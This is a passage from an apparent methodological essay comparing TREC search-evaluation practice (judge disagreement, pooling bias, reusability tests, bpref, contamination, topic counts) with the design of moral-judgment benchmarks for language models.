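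Judges who agreed on what the searcher wanted could still disagree about which pages to accept. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both judges thought the searcher wanted a distance or travel time, but one accepted pages that said only that the airport was near Paris, and the other rejected them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.08.

Parry and colleagues then chose three topics with low, middling and high agreement. For each topic, they prepared two descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and gave one to half of the judges and the other to the rest. They conclude that fixed descriptions reduce ambiguity. Agreement was higher on the middling topic than on the low-agreement topic, by 24% in one group and 46% in the other. From the middling topic to the high-agreement topic, it fell by 8% in one group and rose by 19% in the other.

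However, these percentages compare different topics, not the same topic with and without a description, so they don't show how much the descriptions helped. Some judges also agreed well despite having different descriptions. Parry and colleagues suspect that ambiguous query wording is the biggest cause of disagreement, whatever description accompanies the query.

Webber tested longer instructions more directly. Two high school students judged documents for a lawsuit topic about destroying or keeping evidence. They had only a one-sentence topic for some documents and five pages of guidelines with examples for others. The topic authority had written the guidelines after dozens of hours of working with research teams. The students' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.519 with the short version and 0.528 with the long one. Agreement with the official labels rose from 0.454 to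 0.555 for one student and fell from 0.710 to 0.637 for the other.

The published version, *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement* (Webber, Toth and Desamito, 2012), reports no significant increase in agreement. The experiment covered one topic and two judges, and Webber chose the sample size to detect a change in kappa of about 0.23, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Most of the documents were ones that research teams had appealed, so they were presumably harder to judge than average.

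Unclear instructions may not be the main problem. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites an analysis of appealed judgments which found that most errors were plain failures to follow the guidelines, although teams tended to appeal only obvious errors. Discussion among assessors may help more than longer guidelines. Webber notes that six master's students rejudged TREC documents over six months, with a trial set and regular meetings. Their kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.45 to 0.51 at TREC-4. But when people discuss their judgments, one may defer to another, which on a moral benchmark would hide a real difference in values.

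In moral scenarios, extra context should help most where judges have assumed different facts, such as how much money the person with the brother has. Clearer questions should also help, because "Was it wrong?" could mean that the person should have acted differently, that they deserve blame, or that they broke a rule. Examples of borderline cases might bring judges' thresholds closer together, though the results with Webber's guidelines are not encouraging.

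Adding context can't resolve a disagreement between people who accept the same facts but weigh honesty and kindness differently. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, telling the judges the bad consequences of each action barely raised their agreement, so much of their disagreement seems to come from such differences in weighting or from facts that the descriptions still left out. A scenario's author could force agreement by adding that honesty matters most in this case, but the benchmark would then test whether models follow instructions.

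### If there is no ground truth

A more basic objection is that there is no ground truth against which to check a moral benchmark's labels. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 52 compared models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that these standards are not ground truth, because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Their argument allows that moral truths may exist, but holds that we have no access to them that would settle such disagreements. They make an exception for extreme cases, which presumably covers some of the clear-cut scenarios in benchmarks such as ETHICS, so the objection is strongest for contested items.

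One reply is to claim only that model A matches a certain group's verdicts more often than model B, which is true or false whatever the moral truth may be. Voorhees likewise defended comparisons between search systems while calling their absolute scores not meaningful. But this claim is only about agreement with that group. If another group's labels reverse the order, neither order shows which model is better.

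A benchmark can also be presented as measuring only agreement with a named standard. A hospital might reasonably want to know whether a model's advice follows the hospital's code of ethics, even if philosophers dispute the code. People who reject the standard can ignore the ranking or build a benchmark on a different standard. This approach fails if the benchmark's title describes it as a measure of "morality" and the standard appears only in an appendix.

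Snoswell and colleagues would replace ground truth with reasonableness. They describe a reasonable agent as one that reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Two models could then give opposite verdicts on the 6-to-4 scenario and both score well. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense, while 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

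Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) put part of this into practice in *Discerning What Matters*. They asked models to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In the first of two experiments, 590 people compared answers to 12 published scenarios. The answers came from six models, all now outdated, and from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario.

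The second experiment used new scenarios with the relevant features buried among irrelevant details. Several models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. A benchmark that scored only verdicts on ready-made dilemmas would not have revealed this weakness.

Scoring reasons still requires judges, and they disagree about reasons too. In the first experiment, an average of 72% of the judges chose the more popular of two answers. But about 12 people judged each pair, so even if they had all chosen at random, the more popular answer would still have received about 61% of the votes on average.

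### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* shows that comparing verdicts can miss differences in the principles behind them. Its three strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of 500 items, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. For some verdicts, the judges and models also selected the moral principles behind their decisions, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The models' selections matched the judges' much less closely than their verdicts did.

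In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three human judges and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the judges rejected it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. These different reasons could lead to different verdicts in a new case. If the driver of the stolen car had instead said that the toll booth was closed, someone concerned with the duty to pay might accept the excuse, while someone concerned with the theft might not.

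The paper measures how far the chosen principles overlapped, calculated as for relevance judgments:

| Items | Among human judges | Between human judges and models | Among the three strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

The human judges agreed with each other only slightly more than with the models, so the low overlap between people and models is weak evidence that models reason differently. The overall pattern of choices is better evidence. On duties and excuses, the judges most often chose "irrelevant", at 38%, while the strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. The models also invoked promise-keeping much less often than the judges did. All five judges had a broadly Central European background, so another group might show a different pattern.

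These comparisons concern only the reasons that people and models state. A model could reach its verdict in one way and justify it in another. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their review that checked whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict.

### A stable ranking of the wrong thing

Thomas and colleagues distinguish an evaluation's reliability (whether it gives the same result when repeated) from its validity (whether it measures what we care about). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. In the early years of TREC's web track, several teams tested whether links between pages improved search and concluded that they didn't help or even made it worse. Links are in fact extremely useful for web search, but the track's tasks and definition of relevance did not reflect how people used the web.

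The same could happen with moral advice. If every group of judges prefers long, polite answers, their label sets might all rank the models in the same order. Kendall's tau between the rankings would then be 1, even though the benchmark was measuring length and politeness. Adding another group with the same preference would only make the result look more reliable. Thomas and colleagues similarly warn that, in search, a new measure and users' clicks may agree because both respond to key terms in a page's title rather than to the page's relevance.

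For search, they recommend checking an evaluation against the judgments of people who had the information need. No such judgments exist for a contested moral question, but another of their checks could still work. In this check, a researcher makes an answer worse in a known way and sees whether its score falls. For the teacher's dilemma, the researcher could take a good answer and remove every mention of the harm to the students, while keeping its length and tone. People who disagree about whether to report the friend should still agree that the edited answer is worse. If its score doesn't fall, the benchmark is missing something that matters to both sides, even if its ranking is stable. If the score does fall, the benchmark can detect that fault, but the test doesn't show whether it is right about cases where the two sides disagree.

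## Is a fixed benchmark fair to models built after it?

A benchmark's makers often choose its scenarios and criteria with that year's models in mind. Later models can lose points for good answers that the labels don't cover, and they can gain unearned points if their developers trained them on the benchmark or something close to it. Retrieval researchers have studied the first problem since the early 1990s. The second has become more pressing with language models, which learn from much of the public web.

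### How good results can lose points

TREC's judges read only the pool, which is usually the top 100 documents from each run, and every document outside it counts as not relevant. A system built later contributed nothing to the pool, so some of its results may be documents that no judge has read.

Suppose judges found four relevant documents in a topic's pool. An old system returns three of them, at ranks 1, 2 and 5, and rejected documents at ranks 3 and 4. A new system returns two of the four, at ranks 1 and 5, and a rejected document at rank 3. Its documents at ranks 2 and 4 were never in the pool. The old system's average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/4, or 0.65, and the new system's is (1 + 2/5)/4, or 0.35. If a judge now reads the two unjudged documents and finds both relevant, the topic has six relevant documents. The old system's score falls to 0.43 and the new one's rises to 0.59, which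 reverses their order.

TREC's pools certainly missed relevant documents. Sanderson reports that Harman had judges look at ranks 101 to 200 as well. They found 11% more relevant documents for TREC-2, where she checked a sample of runs and topics, and 21% more for TREC-3, where she checked them all. She considered this level of completeness quite acceptable. Justin Zobel later fitted a curve to the number of relevant documents found, n, as the pool depth p increased:

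n = Cpˢ − 1

C and s are constants. The fit was so close that Zobel extended the curve to a depth of 500, where he expected the extra relevant documents to be twice as many as those found at a depth of 100.

A collection can have missing documents and still be fair if they are spread evenly over the systems. Every score is then wrong by a similar amount, as with random disagreement between judges, so the systems should stay in the same order. But the missing documents may be mostly ones that new systems find, which would make the collection unfair to those systems.

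### Tests that leave a system out

Zobel tested for this by treating each run in turn as if it had never taken part. He removed from the label set the relevant documents that only that run had found, ranked all the runs again and compared the result with the original ranking. The runs he left out changed places relatively little, which he took as a good sign for reuse.

The test had a weakness. Research groups usually submit several similar runs, so removing one run's contribution does little if the others remain in the pool. Stefan Büttcher and colleagues therefore removed whole groups from the pool of TREC's 2006 Terabyte track, and again the runs they left out moved only slightly. Voorhees (2020), in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, calls this procedure the "leave out uniques" test and reports both Kendall's tau and the largest number of places any run drops.

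However, even a whole group's runs resemble the other runs of the same year. To simulate the arrival of a better system, Büttcher and colleagues removed the relevant documents that only manual runs had found. Manual runs, which people help to produce, are usually the richest source of relevant documents. This time, the manual runs' rankings changed somewhat.

The most direct test is to wait for new systems and then judge what they find. Voorhees, in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, describes how she, Ian Soboroff and Jimmy Lin did this with the TREC-8 collection. Its original pool came from 71 runs submitted in 1999 and contained 86,830 judged documents. For the same topics, the researchers ran five systems from 2021, three of which were built on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Judges then read the unjudged documents in the top 50 results of these runs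 and of TREC-8 runs that had not contributed to the original pool.

Of the 3,842 newly judged documents, only 158 were relevant, and no run had more than 23 of them. The old and expanded label sets ranked the runs in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.993. The 22-year-old collection was therefore fair to a kind of system its makers could not have foreseen. Voorhees points out that a new system would be scored unfairly only if it found many unknown relevant documents and ranked them above the known ones.

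TREC-8 had unusually deep pools for a collection of about 525,000 documents. Results were less reassuring for TREC-COVID, which NIST and its partners built quickly during the 2020 pandemic. Its first round had 143 runs but only about 8,500 judgments. When Voorhees rescored these runs with the second round's judgments added, tau between the two rankings was 0.945 for precision at 5, well above the usual threshold, yet one run moved 33 places in the ranking.

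### Pools that failed

The best-known case of an unfair pool comes from TREC's Robust track in 2005. Sanderson reports that Buckley and colleagues studied a run that would have scored poorly if it had not contributed to the pool. Most of the relevant documents in that pool contained at least one word from the topic's title, but this run had found many that contained none.

The collection's size was probably an important cause. Most search systems rank documents that contain the title words first. In a small collection, the top 100 results include all the best of these documents and some others, but in a large one, documents with the title words can fill all 100 places. Since the number of judges can't grow with the collection, a pool of fixed depth becomes more biased towards obvious matches as more documents are added. In 2010 Sanderson knew of only this one run that would have fared so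 badly, but he noted that few researchers looked for such problems.

A larger failure followed in TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, whose collection was 3.7 times the size of the previous one. Judges read the top ten results of each run, and software then suggested other documents likely to be relevant. This process had worked in 2019 and 2020. In 2021, after 13,058 judgments, more than half of the judged documents were relevant for 40 of the 57 topics, so the judges had probably missed many other relevant documents.

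Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude in *Too Many Relevants* that the collection is not reusable. Measures that depend on recall are unreliable even for the systems that contributed to the pool, because nobody knows how many relevant documents exist. Measures of the first few results don't help either, because a perfect score is easy to get on many topics. A high share of relevant documents is only a warning sign, though. On some TREC-COVID topics, almost three-quarters of the judged documents were relevant, yet the finished collection passed its stability tests, partly because judges had read about 1% of the documents for some topics.

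Methods that find relevant documents more efficiently are the obvious remedy and can introduce a bias of their own. In 2017 TREC tried a method that selects documents for judging from whichever runs have been producing the largest number of relevant ones. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its first 100 results and supplied a third of the relevant documents in the resulting label set. In simulations with about 300 judgments per topic, this method made one run drop 11 places on precision at 10, while a form of random sampling led to a drop of only one place. On mean average precision the method did better than sampling, with a largest drop of 2 places against 7. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest possible one.

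### Scoring with unjudged items

Retrieval researchers have also designed measures that do not treat every unjudged document as a failure. Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees introduced bpref in 2004. It ignores unjudged documents and checks whether the relevant documents rank above the ones that a judge has rejected:

bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the relevant documents retrieved, of [1 − (rejected documents ranked higher) / min(R, N)]

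R is the number of documents judged relevant and N the number rejected as non-relevant. Only the first R rejected documents count, so no term can fall below zero. In the example, the new system has one relevant document with no rejected documents above it and another with one rejected document above it. If judges rejected at least four documents in the pool, the system's bpref is (1 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.44.

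Inferred average precision, by Emine Yilmaz and Javed Aslam, instead estimates how many of the unjudged documents are relevant. For a relevant document at rank k, it replaces precision with

1/k + (k − 1)/k × d/(k − 1) × rel/(rel + nonrel)

Here rel and nonrel are the numbers of judged relevant and non-relevant documents above rank k. The number d counts all judged documents above that rank, plus the unjudged ones that would have entered the pool if the run had contributed to it. The full formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. The estimate rests on the assumption that unjudged documents are relevant as often as the judged ones around them. At rank 5, the new system has one relevant, one non-relevant and two unjudged documents above it, so its estimated precision is 1/5 + 4/5 × 4/4 × 1/2, or 0.6. Its precision at rank 1 is 1, and its inferred average precision is 1.6/4, or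 0.40.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, original labels | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| bpref | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Inferred average precision | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average precision after judging everything | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Both measures narrow the gap, but the old system stays ahead. Bpref gives no credit for the two unjudged documents, and inferred average precision credits them only at the average rate. That estimate is reasonable when organisers judge a random sample of the pool, and several evaluations adopted the measure for use with such samples. The estimate is much less reliable for a new kind of system, whose unjudged documents may be better or worse than those in the old pool.

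Baillie and colleagues suggested the simpler precaution of counting the unjudged documents each run retrieved. If one run has many more than another, the comparison is suspect. In the example, two of the new system's first five documents are unjudged and none of the old system's are, so a careful researcher would have those two judged before deciding which system is better.

### Who chose the scenarios?

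A value-judgment benchmark can have up to three pools: scenarios, candidate answers and scoring criteria. A benchmark with fixed verdicts has no unjudged answers, but its makers still selected the scenarios, and other scenarios could have produced a different ranking of models.

Suppose model A is right on 90% of family disputes and 70% of workplace dilemmas, while model B is right on 80% and 85%. If four-fifths of the scenarios are family disputes and the rest are workplace dilemmas, A leads by 86% to 81%. If the scenarios are split evenly, B leads by 82.5% to 80%. In both cases, all the labels can be correct and the judges unanimous.

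Many moral benchmarks draw on the same scenarios. Of the 45 datasets that Clausen and colleagues surveyed, 27 belong to a network that reuses or imitates one another's material. The most common web source is a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Clausen and colleagues warn that such platforms mostly reflect young men in North America. People also choose what to post there, so disputes with relatives and flatmates are likely to outnumber the moral problems that nurses or tax inspectors face at work.

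Other builders have used advice columns, film scripts, games, newspapers and reports by Human Rights Watch. Each source has its own slant, but a benchmark that combines several depends less on any one of them. Translating a benchmark doesn't remove its slant. The moral questions in OpenAI's multilingual version of a widely used test all concern the moral standards of the United States in 2020, whatever language they are in. Global-MMLU, a later benchmark, has human translations in 14 languages and took 10 of them directly from that version.

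Language models also write scenarios, which is fast and lets builders cover subjects that people seldom post about. But Clausen and colleagues point out that this introduces some circularity, and that the scenarios may follow patterns not found in natural text. A model might more easily handle dilemmas written by a closely related model. If so, the benchmark would favour one developer's models, and perhaps one generation of them.

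*MoReBench* shows how people and models can share this work. Its 1,000 scenarios come from an existing collection of everyday dilemmas, another of dilemmas faced by AI systems, and ethics case studies, debate competitions and research papers. A language model expanded some of the scenarios, with instructions to raise the stakes, add time pressure and make the choice very difficult. In about 59% of all the scenarios, the model being tested has to advise someone, and in the rest it has to act itself.

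### Answers and criteria as pools

A fixed list of candidate answers can be unfair to new models in the same way a document pool can. If a new model taking *D2VBench* suggests a compromise that is not on the list, the matching model has to pick the closest option, which may be worse than the new model's answer.

TREC's question-answering track, which began in 1999, had this problem from the start. The organisers could not use its judgments to score a completely new run, so they could not spread the work of judging over later experiments. For questions that asked for a definition, judges listed nuggets, as they now do for summaries. The list for "What is a golden parachute?" had six, including that it is an agreement between a company and its top executives, that it pays them if they lose their jobs, and that the payment is usually generous. For these questions, system rankings based on different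 judges' decisions had a tau of 0.848, compared with over 0.9 for questions with short factual answers.

Scoring criteria for moral answers are much like these nuggets, because the people who write them determine which good points can earn credit. The 53 experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench* had an average age of 39, and about three-quarters were men. Nearly two-thirds had doctorates, and the others had lower degrees and professional experience related to moral philosophy. About 55% came from the United States, 17% from the United Kingdom and 11% from Canada.

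The criteria had to suit most good answers to a scenario without relying on a particular moral theory. A second expert reviewed each list, adding missing points, splitting criteria that tested two things at once, merging duplicates and removing claims that many moral philosophers would reject. The research team then reviewed the result. The finished lists had 23 criteria on average.

Experts are told to work from the scenario, and their instructions do not mention any model's answers. Unlike in a TREC pool, then, no model gains an advantage by having contributed to the list. A list can still omit good points that its two authors did not think of.

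One scenario concerns a Himalayan expedition whose strongest climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The climbers can turn back or push on for medical research. Judges score answers against a list of 20 criteria. An answer gains credit for noting that Alex's illness could be a warning for the others, and that turning back could cost the team its grant funding. It loses credit for suggesting that Alex should stay behind. No criterion covers whether Alex, who is already mildly confused, can still give meaningful consent to going on. A model that raised this point would get no credit for it unless a judge interpreted one of the broader criteria loosely enough to include it.

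Suppose a benchmark does take its criteria from older models' answers, and has 20 of them with equal weight. An old model meets 12 and a new one meets 10, but the new one also makes five sound points that are not on the list.

| Criteria | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original 20 | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| All 25 | 12/25 = 48% | 15/25 = 60% |

Even three extra points would put the new model ahead. A reader of the original scores would mistake an improvement for a decline and could not detect the error from the scores alone.

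But adding criteria only from the new model's answers would create the opposite bias, because the old model may also have made sound points that nobody listed. When researchers rejudged TREC-8, they included previously unjudged runs from 1999 along with runs from 2021. Builders of moral benchmarks can do the same by collecting unlisted points from both old and new answers, hiding which model made them, and asking the experts which belong on the list. They would then have to rescore every answer against the longer list.

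Counting the sound points in an answer that the criteria do not list would serve the same purpose as counting the unjudged documents in a run. If this count differed greatly between two models, that would be a reason not to trust their scores. The count would also help explain why the experts' own good arguments for *MoReBench* averaged only 0.53 to 0.55. A 500-word argument may be too short to cover 23 criteria, but the experts may also have used many of their words on good points that the criteria did not include.

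Length is a known problem with such lists, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In three of the five model families tested for *MoReBench*, the smallest model scored highest on its written reasoning. *MoReBench* suggests that small models write out more of their intermediate steps. When scores were adjusted for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. A fixed list of criteria could therefore penalise a later model for being more concise, just as an old pool can penalise a search system for finding unusual documents.

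### When models learn the judges' opinions

As a benchmark ages, its bias can shift from penalising new models to favouring them, because developers learn what scores well. Parry and colleagues examined how far this had gone with the 2019 Deep Learning collection, which papers at two conferences in 2024 cited 32 times. Their human baseline was the nDCG of about 0.81 that their new judges' combined grades had achieved against the original labels.

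The leading search systems, which used language models to reorder an initial list of results, already reached 0.78 to 0.80. The remaining gap was smaller than the margin of error. Parry and colleagues knew of no system that had exceeded 0.81, but suggested that any system that did might be overfitted, meaning that it had learned the quirks of these labels instead of becoming better at search. The collection could no longer measure improvement at the top of the results list, but it still could over a longer list. The first 100 results of the best systems contained about 67% of the relevant passages, compared with 86% for the best human rankings.

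A system can learn the judges' opinions without training on their labels. Developers often train a small model to reproduce the rankings of a larger one, chosen because it did well on a popular collection. The small model then picks up the larger one's agreement with those particular judges. Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 contested scenarios, and each version sides with the panel half the time, by chance. The best of the 20 will match the panel on about 59 scenarios, but would match a panel with the opposite views on only about 41.

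Some systems based on large language models did lose places under the new judges' labels, and those that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a simple keyword search fell significantly. Overfitting could explain this, but Parry and colleagues offer another possible explanation. Models that compare a whole list at once tend to rank passages higher if they appear near the top of the list they receive, which hurts their results when the initial list is poor. GPT-4o was more stable when it started from a better list, and RankZephyr, which its developers had trained to resist this tendency, often gained places. The experiment gives reason to suspect overfitting but does not establish how common it is.

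The mechanism is simple for moral scenarios. In the earlier example of two camps, which disagreed on 30% of scenarios, model A scored 84.5% under the honesty camp's labels and 78.5% under the kindness camp's. Suppose its developer now trains it on labels from the honesty camp, which raises its accuracy on the uncontested scenarios from 95% to 98% and its agreement with that camp on the rest from 60% to 100%. Its scores become

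honesty camp: 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 1 = 98.6%

kindness camp: 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0 = 68.6%

Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that the model had improved by 14 points. Only 2 of those points come from judgments that everyone shares, and the other 12 come from matching one camp's opinions. As a model becomes more accurate on uncontested scenarios, more of any further gain has to come from matching one camp on contested ones.

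This makes a human ceiling important for moral benchmarks, but it needs careful interpretation because a model can exceed it by always giving the more common verdict. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every scenario, and each label is the majority verdict of three randomly chosen judges. The label matches the more common verdict 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so a model that always gave that verdict would score 65%. Another randomly chosen person would match the label on only 53% of scenarios.

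Such a model would beat a typical person by 12 points without having learned anything about this particular panel. It would be better at predicting popular opinion, but that doesn't make it morally wiser. A model that reliably scored above 65% would need information about these three judges. The benchmark therefore has two ceilings, one for agreement between people and a higher one for predicting the majority, and only scores above the second are clear evidence of overfitting. Voorhees warns more generally: "Do not interpret measurement error as super-human effectiveness".

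Models may already be near the lower ceiling on some moral benchmarks, as the strongest models were in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. A later model that scored a few points higher on the same items might have better moral judgment, or it might just be more conventional.

### Contamination

A model can learn a benchmark's labels most directly by training on them. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) say the worst kind of contamination happens when a model trains on the test items later used to score it. This inflates the score, and the extent of the problem is hard to measure because developers seldom publish their training data. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), a study of ways to counter contamination, excluded 4 of its 14 candidate models because they showed signs of contamination.

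*The LLM Effect on IR Benchmarks* (Staudinger, Kusa and Hanbury, 2026) analysed 143 publications that reported results on two old TREC search collections. On the 2020 Deep Learning collection, recent systems with language-model components had an nDCG 8.8% higher than the best result from 2020. On the 2004 Robust collection, systems published since 2023 had gained about 20%. But both collections showed measurable contamination, and leaving out the affected topics lowered the systems' scores. The confidence intervals were too wide to determine how much of the gain was real progress and how much came from contamination.

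The TREC-8 experiment found that the old pool had not missed many of the new systems' good results, but it did not test whether a model had seen the labels. Those labels have been public for years, and even a collection with excellent pools can be unusable for models that have memorised it.

Contamination is especially hard to avoid with scenarios from public forums, because the verdicts are often on the same page as the story. A model can learn them without being trained on the benchmark itself. Rewording the stories, as Russo and colleagues did, makes them harder to recognise but leaves the dilemma and the popular answer unchanged. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained on a given benchmark, because it has been online longer. Contamination therefore tends to favour new models, while an outdated list of criteria tends to disadvantage them. The two errors could partly cancel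 out, but this is unreliable because they have different causes and affect different models.

### Renewal and retirement

The surest protection is to write new scenarios after the models have finished training. TREC has long written new topics each year. TREC-COVID did so within a few months, adding five topics in each of its last four rounds while its collection grew from about 47,000 articles to 191,000. Participants could use earlier judgments to improve their systems, so the organisers removed every document already judged for a topic before scoring the next round. This stopped systems from gaining points by repeating known answers, but it also lowered absolute scores and made each round's results less stable, since they rested on fewer judgments.

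*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a series of tests that measure how well web and scientific search systems cope as documents change over time. A moral benchmark could likewise report how a model's score changes from one year's scenarios to the next. But a lower score may only mean that the new scenarios are harder. To find out whether they are, the benchmark's makers would have to run the older models on them too, while those models are still available.

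Keeping labels hidden takes less work than constantly renewing the benchmark. *MoReBench* keeps 500 of its 1,000 scenarios private for this reason. If the two halves are otherwise alike, a model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. Developers who can submit unlimited versions will still learn from the scores alone, as in the example with 20 versions, so the benchmark's makers also need to limit submissions. Outsiders also can't check hidden labels for mistakes or find out which groups of people disagreed with them. One compromise is to publish each set in full, including every judge's answers, once a new set replaces it.

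Having new people judge old scenarios can reveal overfitting that new scenarios labeled by the original judges would miss. If recent models drop in the ranking under the new labels and older ones don't, the recent models have probably learned the first panel's opinions. If the older models also change rank, the two panels may hold different views, or public opinion may have moved since the first judging. Parry and colleagues name the cost of repeating the judging as the main limitation of their method, and they hope to find a way to detect an expired collection with less human effort.

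A benchmark should eventually be retired, at least for comparing the best models. NIST already discourages researchers from using the 2021 Deep Learning collection because its judgments are incomplete. For collections with sound labels, the findings of Parry and colleagues suggest retiring a benchmark from this use once the leading systems match the labels as well as a second group of people does. Age alone is a poor guide, since the TREC-8 pools still worked after 22 years, while the 2019 collection was nearly exhausted after six. A benchmark that can no longer separate the leaders may still identify weak models, and its judges' answers remain useful for studying where people disagree.

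## How many scenarios and how many judges are needed?

With money for 1,000 ratings, the makers of a value-judgment benchmark could have one person judge each of 1,000 scenarios, or five people judge each of 200. They could also divide the work among ten people or several hundred. Retrieval researchers mostly favour more topics over more judging per topic. Machine-learning researchers have recommended anything from one rating per item to 100, largely because they were estimating different things.

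### Why retrieval researchers want more topics

The more one system's lead over another varies from topic to topic, the more topics it takes to establish that the lead is real. Three runs from TREC-8 had mean average precisions of 0.281, 0.324 and 0.373 over 50 topics. The second run beat the first on 34 topics and was level or only slightly behind on the other 16, and a two-sided t-test gave a p-value of 0.002. The third run's lead over the second was larger but less certain, with a p-value of about 0.07. That lead came from large gains on some topics, and the third run was clearly worse on ten others.

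Bodoff and Li split the variation in TREC scores into parts due to systems, topics and the interaction between them. Topics were the largest source, so Bodoff and Li prioritized adding more of them. But a topic that is hard for every system lowers all the scores together, which doesn't affect the ranking. A comparison of two systems depends on the interaction, meaning that some topics suit one system better than the other.

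*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test for language models. About 80% of the variance in a score came from differences between items, and another 10.5% came from how well particular items suited particular models. The best plan was to add items first, then vary the prompt wording once no more items were available.

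Estimates of how many topics are needed have tended to rise. In 1998 Zobel thought 25 were ample if researchers used significance tests. Voorhees and Buckley later found that it took about 50 for a five-point difference to reliably predict which system would do better on other topics. In *Principles for Robust Evaluation Infrastructure* (2011), Zobel, Webber and colleagues wrote that TREC's topic sets were, in hindsight, too small. They said that 50 topics reveal only fairly large differences, and that even 100 are almost certainly too few to detect a small but reliable improvement. Search engine companies use thousands, and one collection at Yahoo had more than 16,000 queries.

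Judges can cover more topics with the same effort if they read fewer documents for each one. Sanderson and Zobel estimated that judging the top ten documents from each run, instead of the top 100, would allow 357 to 454 topics instead of 50. Judges would probably also find more relevant documents in total, because these are concentrated near the top. The Million Query track tried this approach with 1,755 topics. The most efficient design for ranking runs accurately was 250 topics with 20 judgments each, or 5,000 judgments, compared with about 73,000 a year at the early TRECs.

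Voorhees worried that test collections with shallow pools would be harder to reuse, but Carterette found evidence that they were more reusable than people had thought.

These studies compare adding topics with judging more documents per topic, not with adding judges. At TREC, the same judge reads the extra documents for a topic. In a verdict benchmark, extra ratings of a scenario have to come from other people, and the retrieval results don't establish whether those ratings are worth buying.

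### When one rating per item is enough

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off in machine translation. Seven professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations of 181 documents by 15 systems, and six did the same for English-to-Chinese translations by 13 systems. Each translation received ratings from three translators. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

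Giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document also helped, because a harsh rater then lowers every system's score. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations freely. A free-answer benchmark could likewise give one rater all the models' answers to a scenario.

Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that other tasks may have different patterns of disagreement. All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven people, so they can't show whether other translators would have produced the same ranking.

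In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for items with two possible labels. Suppose a benchmark's makers want to know which of two models more often matches the verdict that most people in some population would give. They can pay for a fixed number of labels, each from a person drawn independently from that population. With a large enough budget, they are most likely to pick the better model if they collect one label per item. Dorner and Hardt conjectured that this also holds for small budgets, and a numerical check of more than four billion combinations of settings supported the conjecture.

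A majority vote does make labels more accurate, but not by enough to justify the cost. If each label is correct with probability q, the majority of three labels multiplies the measured gap between two models by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

compared with a single label. This is never more than 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items divides the standard error by √3, or 1.73, which is always the better bargain.

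The earlier pair of models has a true gap of five points, which random errors in 20% of the labels shrink to three. With one label on each of 663 scenarios, the measured gap is two standard errors. If the same 663 labels cover only 221 scenarios, with three labels each, the majority label is wrong 10.4% of the time and the measured gap rises to four points. But that gap is only 1.5 standard errors, and the chance of ranking the worse model first rises from about 2% to about 6%.

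The rule can fail if label errors are more common on scenarios where the better model is right, which could easily happen with contested moral scenarios. In the earlier example where the better model's advantage was on the hard scenarios, using one label per scenario ranked the worse model first. Ranking the better model first would take a majority vote of 11 judges per scenario, and its lead would still be narrow.

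Dorner and Hardt also make exceptions for benchmarks meant to measure a model's exact accuracy, and for items that are expensive to obtain.

### When more ratings per item pay

A single label can't show that people are divided over a scenario, which is a drawback if the benchmark compares a model's answers with the spread of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied this case using seven datasets of human ratings, on subjects such as offensive tweets. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset and used it to simulate ratings from a human panel and two AI models, one that answered just as people do and one that was slightly off. They then looked for the design that made the two AI models easiest to tell apart.

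The answer depended on the measure used to score the models. One measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating and the panel's. For this, it was better to have fewer items and more raters per item, up to 100. With 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item. Another measure counted the items on which one model came closer to the panel than the other did, and for this it was better to add items.

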